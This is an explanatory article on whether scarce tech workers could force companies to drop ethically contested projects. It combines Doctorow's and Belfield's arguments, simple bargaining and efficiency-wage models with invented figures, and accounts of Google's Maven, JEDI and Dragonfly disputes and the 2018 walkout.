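# Worker leverage and ethical objection in tech companies

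## What is the claim about scarce workers and company ethics?

Worker leverage is employees' ability to make a company change a decision because they can harm its business if it refuses. Employees have mostly used it to win better pay, shorter hours and safer workplaces. Around 2018, staff at several large American technology companies began using it to try to stop products and contracts that they thought would hurt other people. Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Employees of Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce wrote open letters about their companies' dealings with the American immigration agencies.

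One popular explanation for why a company that size would give way to a few thousand of its staff is that it could not easily replace them. Demand for programmers was so high that a refusal or resignation hurt the company more than the employee. If that is right, these employees' influence depended on the job market and should have shrunk when tech companies began laying people off in large numbers after 2022.

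### Doctorow's argument

The best-known version comes from Cory Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner on technology policy, who published it in 2025 as *Tech Workers Versus Enshittification*, in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large professional society for computing. "Enshittification" is Doctorow's word for the way an online platform is good to its users at first, then abuses them to please its business customers, and finally abuses those customers too and keeps the gains for itself. (DCHP, a historical dictionary of Canadian English, quotes this definition from a piece Doctorow wrote in January 2023.)

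In Doctorow's account, executives always wanted to make their products worse for users, but four things held them back: competitors, regulators, rival technologies such as ad blockers, and staff they needed to keep. When you can "quit your job, walk across the street, and get a better one" on the same day, you have little to fear from a manager, and the manager has good reason to keep you happy. So an engineer could refuse to make a product worse and expect not to be punished.

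To explain why staff would also want to refuse, Doctorow borrows the term "vocational awe" from the librarian Fobazi Ettarh, who used it for people who put up with long hours and bad conditions because they believe in the social value of their work. Tech companies encouraged this belief with grand mission statements and got a lot of unpaid overtime from it. But people who had missed family funerals to finish a product were also unwilling to wreck it later.

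Doctorow says tech companies then cut more than 400,000 jobs in two years, and the power of the remaining staff "was shattered". He thinks something like this was bound to happen, because high wages draw more people into a trade and give employers a reason to move the work abroad. He also sees AI coding tools as a threat, because they could turn programmers into reviewers of machine-written code, who are easier to replace. He advises workers to form unions.

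The article is an opinion piece. It cites sources for the layoffs and for conditions in Amazon's warehouses, but it gives no example of management backing down after a team refused to build something harmful. Its central claim is therefore based on a general picture of how the industry used to work.

### An older version, from an employer

The idea was circulating well before the layoffs. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), a paper from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, opens with a remark by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. The news site ZDNet had published the remark in May 2019. Hassabis said the best thing AI researchers could do was to "vote with their feet" and not work with companies whose results they disagreed with. He said each of them had "a lot of power" because "there aren't enough researchers to go around".

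Hassabis employed many of those researchers, so his making this claim suggests that managers did worry about losing people. It was also a fairly comfortable claim for him to make, because DeepMind was competing for the same small group and might well hire a researcher who left a less scrupulous company.

Hassabis was talking about AI researchers, a small group with rare training, and mostly about leaving, while Doctorow is talking about tech staff in general who stay and argue because they know they could leave. Layoffs among ordinary programmers could therefore stop Doctorow's mechanism from working without much affecting Hassabis's.

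### Who these workers are and what they stand to lose

"Tech worker" has no agreed definition. In the narrow sense it means the people who design and write software. In a wider sense it means everyone a tech company pays, including Amazon's drivers and warehouse staff, who are not generally seen as hard to replace. The argument about scarcity concerns salaried professionals such as engineers, researchers, designers and product managers. Many of them work beside contractors, who usually work for an outside agency. In *The moral injury of having your work enshittified* (2023), an earlier blog post on the same theme, Doctorow writes that salaried staff at the big companies wear blue badges, while contractors wear green ones and don't get stock or free meals. Belfield's "AI community" is a different group, which includes professors, graduate students and campaigners who don't work for any company.

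Few tech workers belong to unions, which bargain with employers on behalf of a whole group so that no member has to threaten to quit alone. In Pluralistic's *The enshittification of tech jobs* (2025), Doctorow argues that tech workers saw no need for a union because they heard from recruiters every day, and that many thought of themselves as future company founders. Their power was individual, and according to the 2023 post, even at its height it did little about senior executives who abused female colleagues.

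Without a union contract, most American employees work "at will", meaning either side can end the job at any time without giving a reason. The law forbids firing people for some reasons, such as race or union activity, but an engineer who tells a manager that a product is immoral often has no clear legal protection. If the argument about scarcity is right, employers hesitate to fire such an engineer because a replacement is hard to find.

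Losing the job can also be expensive for the employee, largely because tech companies pay a good part of the package in company stock. The stock "vests", meaning that it becomes the employee's property, in instalments over several years, commonly four, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the rest. If an engineer with a $400,000 grant that vests evenly over four years resigns after eighteen months, she keeps $150,000 and gives up $250,000, or more if the share price has risen. A rival may offer her a new grant to make up the loss in a tight labour market, where employers compete for few workers, but she probably just loses the money in a slack one, where workers compete for few jobs. Some foreign staff also risk losing their right to stay in the country, because it depends on having an employer.

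### Letters, refusals and resignations

Staff who object to a project can respond in several ways, which differ a good deal in how much they harm the company. A petition or open letter is the mildest. The signatories keep working, and the company suffers only embarrassment, unless it reads the letter as a warning of something worse. Refusing an assignment goes further, because someone else has to do the work or it doesn't get done. In a walkout, employees leave their desks together for a short time, perhaps an hour or a day, to show how many of them care. A strike is a joint stoppage meant to hurt the business, and it often lasts until the employer makes an offer. Resignation is permanent. People use these labels loosely. Belfield, for example, describes the Google walkout of November 2018, in which 20,000 employees and contractors took part, as a one-day strike.

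In the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard names to the basic choice facing members of a failing organisation. They can leave, which is exit, or stay and try to change it, which is voice. Loyalty affects which they choose, since people attached to an organisation will put up with more before they leave.

Hirschman generally expected easy exit to weaken voice. His example was a declining public school. The parents who care most about quality are the first to move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people whose complaints would have had some effect. The same could happen in a company whose most troubled engineers all quit. Doctorow's argument needs the opposite to hold, that staff who can easily leave get a better hearing while they stay. Both can be true, because a threat to leave works only until somebody carries it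 out. Hirschman later accepted that exit and voice sometimes reinforce each other, after mass emigration from East Germany in 1989 drove many who stayed to protest in the streets.

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, TurnTrout describes spending months trying to stop Google from supplying the Department of Homeland Security's contractors and, later, from giving way to the Pentagon over military AI. This recent attempt at voice ended in exit. Google lost a researcher who was also a persistent internal critic, and managers might not mind losing the critic.

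### Objections to products and disputes over treatment

Here, an ethical objection means opposition by staff to a product, customer or contract because of the harm they think it does. It doesn't include complaints about their own pay, hours or treatment. A company can settle a pay dispute with one valued engineer by giving that engineer a raise without anyone else knowing, but dropping a military contract affects the whole company. Meeting an ethical objection may mean giving up a whole line of business, so workers with ample leverage to win a raise could have far too little to get such an objection met.

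Objections to a company's products and complaints about its treatment of workers often occur together. At Google in 2018, about 3,000 employees signed the letter against Project Maven in April, and in November employees walked out over sexual harassment and the company's handling of it. According to Belfield, the walkout contributed to the end of forced arbitration for full-time staff, a rule that had kept their complaints out of court. Doctorow moves within a few paragraphs from harm to users to toilet breaks for delivery drivers. Mixing the two makes sense when urging people to join a union, but it is less helpful for working out whether scarcity ever protected anyone besides the workers themselves.

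### Four claims in one

The argument runs several assertions together, and a person could easily accept some of them and reject others:

1. Skilled tech staff were scarce.
2. Their scarcity made their objections costly to ignore.
3. Companies changed decisions as a result.
4. The surplus of applicants after the layoffs removed that power.

Scarcity is the easiest part of the claim to check, since it shows up in pay and unfilled vacancies. Belfield cites a 2018 New York Times report that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could make between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and stock. But scarcity varied by job. Doctorow wrote in a 2023 post that the big companies turned salaried jobs into contract work whenever plenty of people could do them, so even during the boom some people in the same building had almost no leverage.

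Whether companies could safely ignore objections depends on how many objectors would have left. GZERO Media's *Silicon Valley, Ethics and AI* quotes a well-placed reader in Silicon Valley who said during the Maven dispute that "Money matters to people". The reader thought most employees who had built a career at Google would not give it up over a bit of military work. A manager who agreed could ignore a petition even when workers were very scarce. Belfield cites a little evidence against this view, a small survey of British tech workers in which 16% of those in AI said they had left a company over a product they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of tech workers overall. The survey is too small to settle much, but it suggests that at least some AI staff would leave over an ethical objection.

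It is harder to show that companies changed course because of this cost, since a company that drops a project after a protest may have had other reasons. Doctorow's accounts differ on this point. In the 2023 post, staff win an argument when they can tell management that a bad idea will also lose money, because customers will leave or a regulator will step in. If they can say only that they would be ashamed, they lose. In the 2025 blog post, staff held out long after competition and regulation had stopped restraining companies. If the earlier account is closer to the truth, some of the apparent power of scarce workers was really management's fear of customers and regulators, which staff invoked in their arguments.

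Doctorow writes in another post on Pluralistic (2025) that the surplus of workers lets an employer tell those who remain that a laid-off colleague would be glad to have their job. His examples of the change are mostly about pay and workload. One job candidate went through eight rounds of interviews, asked for 12% more than the company had offered, and lost the offer. That is decent evidence that applicants had become weaker at bargaining for themselves, but little evidence that companies now overrule ethical objections they would once have accepted. The surplus has not reached everyone, either. In June 2026, seven years after telling researchers to vote with their feet, Hassabis described the market for AI talent as the most "ferociously competitive" the tech industry had ever seen (Semafor, *DeepMind chief Demis Hassabis says Google's still winning AI talent*).

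## Why does difficulty in hiring give an objecting employee power?

Replacing an employee and finding a new job both take time and money, so the side that would lose less by parting has the advantage. In *Worker Collective Action in the 21th Century Labor Market*, Naidu says economists usually reply to people who talk about power at work that perfect competition and perfect information leave no room for it. In such a market, a company could replace an engineer who refused an assignment by the same afternoon, and the engineer could find an equally good job just as fast, so neither would lose anything by parting.

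The 2010 law article *The Relative Bargaining Power of Employers and Unions*, by Dau-Schmidt and Ellis, defines bargaining power as the ability to get an opponent to accept an agreement on your terms. You have more of it when the other side would lose a lot without an agreement and you would lose little. Dau-Schmidt and Ellis had a union negotiating over wages in mind, but the definition works just as well for a dispute over a military contract.

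### How many people have to refuse

Let V be what a project is worth to the company, and let r be the cost of losing and replacing one employee who refuses to work on it. If n people refuse and the company loses them all, it pays n × r. A company that cares only about money drops the project once that cost reaches V, so the number of refusers needed is V / r, rounded up.

In an invented example, a project is worth $5 million, and the company must replace each employee who refuses to work on it. In a tight labor market, filling a post takes six months, each month costs $100,000 in delayed work, and recruiting costs another $100,000. Each refusal therefore costs $700,000, and eight would cost $5.6 million, enough to wipe out the project's value. In a slack market, filling the post takes six weeks and recruiting costs $50,000, so each refusal costs $200,000 and it would take 25 to have the same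 effect.

How many people must refuse depends as much on the size of the contract as on the state of the labor market. Stopping a $500 million project would require 715 people to refuse in the tight market and 2,500 in the slack one.

We can expect r to fall in a slack market. Equitable Growth's *Employers may be behind the problems with U.S. hiring* explains that employers spend less on searching when plenty of applicants come to them, and can offer lower starting pay. But searching is a small part of the cost of hiring. *Hiring costs and labor market tightness* (Muehlemann and Strupler Leiser, 2018) estimates that hiring a skilled worker in Switzerland costs about 16 weeks' wages on average, with only 21% of that spent on the search. The rest comes from the new hire's low initial output, formal training, and the time colleagues spend showing them what to do.

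Those later costs also depend on the market, though less than the invented example might suggest. Using German data, Linckh, Muehlemann and Pfeifer (2024), in *Beggars cannot be choosers*, found that firms in tighter markets hired weaker candidates, who took longer to settle in. A one-standard-deviation increase in tightness was associated with a 10% longer adaptation period and 12% more informal training. If those were the only costs, r would be far less than three and a half times as high in a boom. Most of the cost in the example comes from work left undone while the post is empty, which the Swiss breakdown does not include. That cost is probably real, since Le Barbanchon, Ronchi and Sauvagnat, in *Hiring Difficulties and Firm Growth*, found that hiring difficulties reduced firms' sales and profits, with larger effects for highly skilled and specialised jobs.

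Studying firms where an employee died unexpectedly gives a much higher estimate of r. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger and Heining, 2022) compared about 34,000 small German firms that had lost someone this way with similar firms that had not. The remaining workers' pay rose by about 0.6% in the following year, and they became more likely to stay. The firms would have had no reason to treat these workers differently if they could have hired an equally good replacement at once. Jäger and Heining inferred that replacing a worker costs roughly two years of that worker's salary, whereas employers surveyed typically report about one month's pay for hiring and training. For an engineer on $20,000 a month, two years' salary is $480,000, which is between the two invented figures.

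These results may not apply as well to a large tech company, because the firms studied had fewer than 30 employees and a company with thousands of engineers can move someone over from another team. Employers also get no notice of a sudden death, as they usually do of a resignation. Jäger argued, however, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (2017), that the results plausibly carry over to people who quit or whom another firm hires away.

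Jäger and Heining also found that each additional hire costs more than the one before. This helps objectors because it takes fewer refusers to stop a project than n = V / r gives, which assumes the same replacement cost for each. If the first replacement in the slack market cost $200,000 and each further one cost $50,000 more than the last, 12 refusers could stop the $5 million project instead of 25.

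### What refusing costs the employee

A threat to refuse has little effect unless management believes the employee would carry it out, which depends partly on the cost of job loss. Grant and Strain (1990), in *'The Power of the Sack'*, measured this cost for Canada as the income a representative worker would lose if dismissed or laid off. They thought it a better guide to bargaining power than the unemployment rate because it reflects how much money is at stake.

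Suppose an engineer earns $20,000 a month and expects to lose her job if she refuses to work on a project. Refusing costs her $20,000 if she finds another job at the same pay in one month, and $140,000 if the search takes seven. If she would sacrifice up to $60,000 to avoid the project, she refuses in the first case and does the work in the second, although her opinion of the project is the same in both.

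Objecting employees have less power when workers are easy to replace, because each refusal hurts the company less and fewer people are willing to refuse. Suppose 40 employees object to the same $5 million project. Thirty of them would each give up $60,000 to stay out of it, and the other ten would each give up $200,000.

| Invented example | Tight market | Slack market |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company of each refuser | $700,000 | $200,000 |
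| Refusers needed to stop the project | 8 | 25 |
| Pay each refuser loses while searching | $20,000 | $140,000 |
| Objectors willing to refuse, out of 40 | 40 | 10 |

The objectors have five times as many willing refusers as they need in the tight market, but fewer than half as many as they need in the slack market. The same 40 people with the same convictions go from winning easily to losing badly, which is the main reason to think Doctorow's story about the layoffs could be right.

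Some of the best evidence that people speak up less when jobs are scarce comes from sexual harassment complaints. In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2022) studied charges that American workers filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Fewer complaints could simply mean less harassment, so they looked at the share of charges that had merit, which should rise if fear of losing their jobs stops people from filing weaker cases. That share rose slightly with unemployment, with each extra percentage point making a charge 0.5% to 0.7% more likely to have merit. A cut to unemployment benefits in North Carolina had a much larger effect. After the state reduced the maximum weekly payment from $535 to $350 and paid it for fewer weeks, the share of charges with merit rose by 7 percentage points, or more than 30%, relative to other states.

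This supports the employee's half of the model, but $185 a week would hardly affect a well-paid engineer's decision. Harassment victims are also trying to end their own mistreatment. Somebody who objects to a product is usually trying to protect strangers, so a smaller risk might deter them.

### Unemployment as discipline

Economists have long suspected that unemployment makes employees more obedient. In *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984) start from the fact that employers can't watch everyone all the time. If a worker fired for slacking can immediately get an identical job, firing is no punishment. So each firm pays slightly above the going rate to give its workers something to lose. When every firm does this, the advantage disappears, but the higher wages also lead firms to hire fewer people. This creates unemployment, and the prospect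 of being unemployed makes workers put in the effort.

In their model, workers put in the effort only if

w ≥ B + e + (e / q) × (b / u + i)

where w is the wage, B is unemployment benefit, e is the cost of the effort to the worker, q is the rate at which the employer catches people slacking, b is the rate at which people lose jobs for unrelated reasons, u is the unemployment rate and i is the interest rate. The important part is b / u. When unemployment doubles, b / u halves, and the employer can get the same obedience for less money. As unemployment approaches zero, b / u grows without limit, and no wage is high enough.

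This model closely fits an engineer who quietly slows her work on a feature she thinks is harmful. Open refusal is easier to punish because the manager doesn't have to detect it first.

The model also gives some reason to doubt that high pay is a sign of power. Belfield reasonably takes the large salaries of AI specialists as evidence that companies could not find enough of them. But if only one company pays that much, an engineer there has a lot to lose, which may keep her from objecting. Her salary has no such effect if several rivals would pay her the same.

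Shapiro and Stiglitz thought this kind of unemployment mattered most in lower-paid, blue-collar work. They also pointed out that other consequences of losing a job, such as moving house or giving up skills useful only at one firm, can keep workers in line even when jobs are plentiful.

In their model, nobody sets out to create unemployment. The Polish economist Michał Kalecki, in *Political Aspects of Full Employment* (1943), suspected that employers preferred to have some. He wanted to explain why business leaders opposed government spending to create jobs, even though a booming economy would raise their profits. He thought they disliked government interference and much of what governments spent money on, but also feared what would happen if full employment lasted. "The sack" would stop working as a disciplinary measure, the boss's social position would suffer, and workers would grow more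 confident. Business leaders, he wrote, cared more about "discipline in the factories" and "political stability" than about profits.

Kalecki inferred these motives from what business leaders opposed, so this is not strong evidence of what they wanted. If he was even partly right, though, V has to include more than the profit from the project. A company that gives in once shows its staff that refusing works. Suppose the managers of the $5 million project expect backing down to lose them two more projects of the same size. They would then hold out until the refusals cost $15 million, which would take 22 people refusing in the tight market instead of eight.

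The model assumes that the company loses every employee who refuses, but managers could move them to other work instead of firing them. In a tight labor market, reassignment is the obvious choice, because firing one engineer as a warning to the others costs $700,000. The engineer may then lose nothing by refusing, and the company only has to find somebody else for the project. In a slack market, the same warning costs $200,000, so a threat to fire people is easier to believe.

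### How the theory applied to AI staff

Dau-Schmidt and Ellis list five economic conditions that affect how much workers and employers can hurt each other. In 2020, Belfield applied them to AI staff and concluded that four favoured the workers.

A factory can stockpile goods before a strike, but online services need constant maintenance, so Belfield thinks their owners are less able to sit out a dispute. Companies that depend on the public's goodwill are also easier to embarrass. Google is more exposed to this than Palantir, which relies on a smaller number of large clients. The point about goodwill seems stronger than the one about maintenance, since software usually keeps running for a while after its maintainers leave.

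Employees' power also depends on how the company produces things. Some employers can get through a strike with managers and a few easily trained replacements, but AI labs can't because their work takes rare skills. Belfield warned that this could change if the labs moved from research towards applying known methods.

The third condition, the supply of replacements, was the hardest to judge. Estimates of the number of AI specialists in the world ran from 22,400 to 300,000, probably in large part because they counted different groups of people. The difference matters for r because a company that needs a leading researcher has fewer people to choose from than one that needs any competent machine-learning engineer. Belfield also expected the supply to grow, since university enrolments were rising, the British government was paying for 1,000 PhDs, and online courses were training people outside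 universities. A PhD in machine learning typically takes four years in Britain and six in the United States, so a student who started in 2018 would reach the job market between 2022 and 2024. Other things being equal, a larger supply would reduce workers' power, but Belfield thought that demand might grow just as fast and left the question open.

Staff were also fairly committed to acting together, though Belfield wondered whether that would last. Newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might have less in common, but many would have taken a university course on AI ethics.

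The structure of bargaining was the only factor that favoured employers. Few AI staff belonged to a union, and non-disclosure agreements stopped many from airing their concerns even after they left. Staff savings partly made up for this by letting them go without work for a while.

Dau-Schmidt and Ellis were much more pessimistic about workers in general. They argued that information technology had weakened unions in rich countries, because a company could now send any work it could digitise to qualified people elsewhere. Software is among the easiest kinds of work to send abroad. If programmers in America had more leverage than most workers, it must have been because good programmers were scarce in other countries too, or because companies badly wanted them to work in the same building.

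In an appendix, Belfield treats employees as "veto players", a term from political science for people or groups whose agreement is needed for a change. Here the change was for American AI companies and universities to take up research on autonomous weapons, which most of them did not do at the time. The government and managers at several organisations wanted this. Belfield suggests that they thought they needed only each other's agreement, and were unprepared when they turned out to need the employees' agreement too.

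This describes the surprise at Google well, but "veto" is a strong word for what the employees had. Unlike a legislature's veto, their power to block a project lasts only while enough of them would refuse to work on it and the company can't cheaply replace them with people who don't mind. The idea also fits stopping a new project better than ending an existing one, because once a contract is under way, management can continue it by doing nothing, while employees have to push for a change.

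### Getting enough people to refuse at once

So far, each of the 40 objectors in the example has decided alone and assumed that refusing means losing the job. In practice, the risk depends on how many others refuse. If eight people refuse in the tight market, the company drops the project and probably has no reason to fire them. If three refuse, it goes ahead without them.

Support from colleagues can partly make up for a bad job market. An engineer who would give up $60,000 to avoid the project won't accept a certain loss of $140,000. But if she thinks there is a 60% chance that enough colleagues will join her and the company will back down, her expected loss is only $56,000, and she refuses. If everyone is this optimistic, enough people refuse and the company backs down, but if everyone expects the others to keep working, the project goes ahead even though most of the staff hate it.

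An open letter is useful even if it costs the company nothing, because it lets employees find out how many of their colleagues agree with them before anyone takes a serious risk. Signing is much easier than giving up a salary, though, so nobody can tell from the names who would refuse to do the work.

Objecting employees also face a free-rider problem. If the company drops the project, everyone who objected gets what they wanted, including those who kept working on it. Someone who only wants the project stopped would do best to let others take the risk of refusing. This temptation is weaker for someone who can't bear to work on the project herself, because a colleague's refusal doesn't ease her conscience. These movements may therefore depend on a core of people who would refuse whether or not their refusal stopped the project.

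Researchers disagree about whether a tight labor market helps workers act together. *Determinants of US Labor Disputes* (1994) sets out a model in which a union can either strike or press the employer in milder ways during a "holdout". Striking becomes more attractive when local unemployment falls, because strikers have better jobs to turn to. Petach (2024), in *Assessing the Political Aspects of Full Employment*, tested Kalecki's ideas with data on American states from 1993 to 2023 and found that one extra percentage point of unemployment reduced the number of large work stoppages by about 14%. But Pezold, Jäger and Nüss (2023), in *Labor Market Tightness and Union Activity*, used three research designs meant to isolate the effect of the job market and found no systematic effect on strikes, union elections or union membership. They also found that a worker would be only one percentage point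 more likely to vote for a union at the top of the business cycle than at the bottom.

All of this concerns unions, which mostly fight over pay, and large stoppages are rare in the United States. Still, it is a reason to doubt that people organise as soon as the job market allows it. A tight market may make each employee braver without making it easier to find seven others to join them.

### Experts, stock, visas and recruits

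The formula n = V / r also treats employees as interchangeable, and some clearly aren't. If only one person understands a system, no applicant will have that knowledge, whatever salary the company offers. That person's r might be larger than V, in which case a single refusal is enough. Jäger and Heining found signs of this even in small firms. When a highly skilled or specialised worker died, the wages of colleagues in other occupations fell, presumably because their work was worth less without that person. They also found higher replacement costs where few people in the area did the same job. A general surplus of programmers would do little to weaken the position of such employees.

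Unvested stock strengthens the employer's position. Unless a new employer replaces most of the stock, an engineer who forfeits $250,000 of it, as in the earlier example, loses $270,000 by refusing, even in the tight market. She was prepared to give up only $60,000. Shapiro and Stiglitz describe such pay as a bond that the worker forfeits for misbehaving. They note that it gives the firm a reason to fire people just before it has to pay them, and that the firm's concern for its reputation only partly prevents this.

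Employees whose right to stay in the country depends on their job may worry more about having to leave than about losing pay. A colleague with permanent residence can afford a seven-month job search if she has savings, but an engineer on a work visa may have to leave the country long before then. Dahl and Knepper cite related evidence from lower-paid jobs, where a federal immigration enforcement programme made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about poor working conditions. Even during a boom, a company with many staff on work visas could therefore face fewer refusals than you would expect from how strongly its employees object.

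A project can also cost the company money even if nobody refuses to work on it, because it may put off potential applicants. Suppose the company hires 1,000 engineers a year and has to offer each $5,000 more because of a notorious contract. That comes to $5 million, the whole value of the project in the example. Shapiro and Stiglitz doubted that a firm's reputation restrains it much, since applicants rarely know how it has treated past employees. But they were writing about unfair dismissals, which seldom make the news, and applicants are much more likely to hear about a contract that thousands of employees have publicly condemned. The company can ignore this cost more easily in a slack job market, where applicants who dislike the contract may take the job anyway.

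## What did objecting staff win and lose between 2018 and 2021?

Between 2018 and 2021, staff at several American technology companies tried to stop projects worth from less than $200,000 to $10 billion. Their biggest success came early, at Google. Tarnoff, in *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, credits it with inspiring employees elsewhere to try the same thing, but most of the later attempts failed. Tarnoff is sympathetic to the movement and has been involved since 2016 with the Tech Workers Coalition, which helps tech staff organise.

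### Project Maven

The Pentagon wanted software that could label objects in drone footage, so that Air Force analysts would not have to find them all by eye. Google joined the project in September 2017 on an 18-month contract. Google worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, which helped keep Google's role secret.

Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract was worth "only" $9 million. But in emails published in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), Aileen Black of the defence sales team put the whole deal at $25 million to $30 million, with $15 million of it going to Google, and expected the budget to grow to $250 million a year. Black also tied Maven to the Pentagon's plans to move its data to the cloud, which would be worth far more. In June 2018 Greene admitted to staff that the $9 million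 figure had been wrong.

Most employees outside the cloud unit heard about Maven only in February 2018, five months after Google signed the contract. Several senior engineers had already objected in private. Then an employee wrote about the project on Google's internal social network, and opponents drafted a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to pull out of Maven and promise that Google would never "build warfare technology". Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, reported that more than 3,100 people, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed the letter by early April. Nearly 5,000 eventually signed.

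*Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that, besides collecting names, the organisers handed out stickers, kept count of the people who quit, and made sure somebody asked about Maven at every weekly all-hands meeting. Management defended the project at three town halls on AI ethics, with little success.

About a dozen Google employees resigned, in what Gizmodo (2018) described as the company's first known mass resignations over a business decision. One had realised they could no longer honestly recommend the company to others. A few colleagues who stayed went on "interview strikes", refusing to help with recruitment. This let them withdraw some of their labour and make hiring harder while keeping their salaries.

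Early in 2018, a group of influential engineers in the cloud division had already refused their managers' request to build an "air gap", which physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed features like this to handle sensitive government data, and Amazon and Microsoft already offered separate government clouds. The engineers, whom colleagues called the "Group of Nine", refused because they did not want to help the government wage war. Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) relies on four current and former employees, who asked to remain anonymous and differed slightly on the result. One said Google's top technical executive, Urs Hölzle, agreed to postpone the feature, and another said the group got the feature's scope reduced.

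The work these engineers refused would have helped Google win future contracts, so refusing it did not directly stop Maven. Bloomberg noted that the air gap was not very difficult to build and that Google could easily have given the job to someone else. On the simple bargaining model, their refusal should have achieved very little. It probably had more effect than that because other employees admired it. Bloomberg's sources thought it set off the larger protests, which fits the idea that people are more willing to take a risk once they see that colleagues will too.

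On 1 June 2018, Greene told cloud staff that Google would let the contract expire in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven". Greene explained that the backlash had been terrible for the company, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018). Executives had worried about publicity from the beginning. In September 2017, before most staff knew about the deal, the cloud unit's head scientist, Fei-Fei Li, warned colleagues that it would be "red meat to the media".

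The resignations alone cost Google fairly little. At the invented tight-market figure of $700,000 per refusal, losing a dozen people would cost $8.4 million. That is more than half of the $15 million Google expected to receive over 18 months, but very little compared with $250 million a year. Management may have feared that many more would follow.

Pichai later played down the protest, saying "We don't run the company by referendum". He said he had listened to the people who were actually building AI. That could easily be true and the staff still powerful, since Google would have found those people the hardest to replace.

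A week after Greene's announcement, Google published AI principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke internationally accepted norms, but said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue. The people who signed the letter got part of what they wanted, but Google finished the contract instead of cancelling it. The weapons ban covered technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. This left room for argument about software like Maven, which labels images while somebody else makes any decision to strike.

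The Pentagon continued the project. In an email obtained by The Intercept (2019), Google's head of global affairs, Kent Walker, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers, an arrangement Google's ethics reviewers had approved. So Google took its engineers and AI tools off Maven but still rented out computers for it. Google did not remove the weapons pledge until February 2025, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

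### The JEDI cloud contract

The larger contract the sales team wanted was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI. The Pentagon planned to pay a single company up to $10 billion over ten years to store and process its data, including classified material. Google announced in October 2018, four days before bids were due, that it would not take part.

Google said it withdrew its bid for the Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract because it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and because it lacked some of the government certifications that parts of the contract required. It added that it would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had let several companies share it, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*.

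Staff can claim some credit for both reasons Google gave for withdrawing from JEDI. Google wrote the principles in response to the Maven protest, and the Group of Nine had refused to build a feature that would have helped with certification. Bloomberg had warned in June that Google might struggle to win parts of JEDI without it. But Google was behind Amazon and Microsoft in certifications before any staff refused work, and a company that expects to lose has a good reason to present its withdrawal as a matter of principle. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, reports that some people wondered why the principles ruled out JEDI while Google was still working on a censored search engine for China.

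Microsoft employees tried to get their company to withdraw too. In an open letter, they quoted a Pentagon official saying JEDI was "truly about increasing the lethality of our department", according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*. Microsoft bid anyway and won the contract in 2019.

The Pentagon scrapped JEDI in July 2021 after years of disputes with the bidders, and decided to divide the work among several companies. Google soon made plans to compete. The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees had launched that January, promised to fight the bid and "win again", according to Fox Business' *Google to pursue Pentagon cloud-computing contract*. The union lost that fight in December 2022, when the Pentagon chose Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle to share a $9 billion replacement for JEDI. Copp and O'Brien (2022) say the replacement would cover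 secret and top-secret data.

Google stayed out for about four years, then returned once the Pentagon offered the arrangement Google had asked for in 2018. This suggests that its commercial objection to JEDI was at least as serious as its ethical one.

### Project Dragonfly and the strike fund

In August 2018, Google employees learned from the press that the company was developing Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would block results about subjects such as human rights and democracy. Google described the work as exploratory. The project had no customer and so no contract value, but it could have helped Google return to a huge market it had left in 2010.

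Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, resigned over Dragonfly and wrote to a Senate committee about it. He believed five or six others had already cited the project as a reason for quitting. Hundreds of employees signed an open letter against it in November, although some of their colleagues supported returning to China. By then the organisers were getting tired. Belfield quotes two anonymous organisers complaining that employees could not keep playing "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" with one dubious project after another.

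Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer who had spent years pressing Google on ethical issues, then proposed a strike fund to support colleagues who stopped work or resigned if the company went ahead. Fong-Jones offered to match up to $100,000 in donations, and colleagues pledged more than that within hours.

A fund of about $200,000 would not have supported a long strike by well-paid engineers. At the $20,000 a month used in the earlier examples, it would have covered ten of them for one month. But it could have helped people with few savings substantially, and it showed management that some of the letter's signatories were seriously considering a strike.

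Nobody had to use the money. By the end of 2018, Google had told everyone on Dragonfly that it was moving them to other projects, and in July 2019 one of its vice-presidents told a Senate committee that it had terminated the project. This decision lasted better than the one on Maven. But human rights groups had also condemned Dragonfly, and US Vice-President Mike Pence had publicly called on Google to end it. Dropping a search engine for China was likely to please politicians in Washington, many of whom had been annoyed when Google dropped Maven.

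### The Google walkout

The largest stoppage of the period was about how Google treated its own workers. In October 2018 the New York Times reported that Google had paid Andy Rubin, an executive, $90 million when he left, despite a sexual misconduct accusation that the company found credible. Rubin disputed the story. A week later, on 1 November, about 20,000 employees and contractors in 50 cities walked out.

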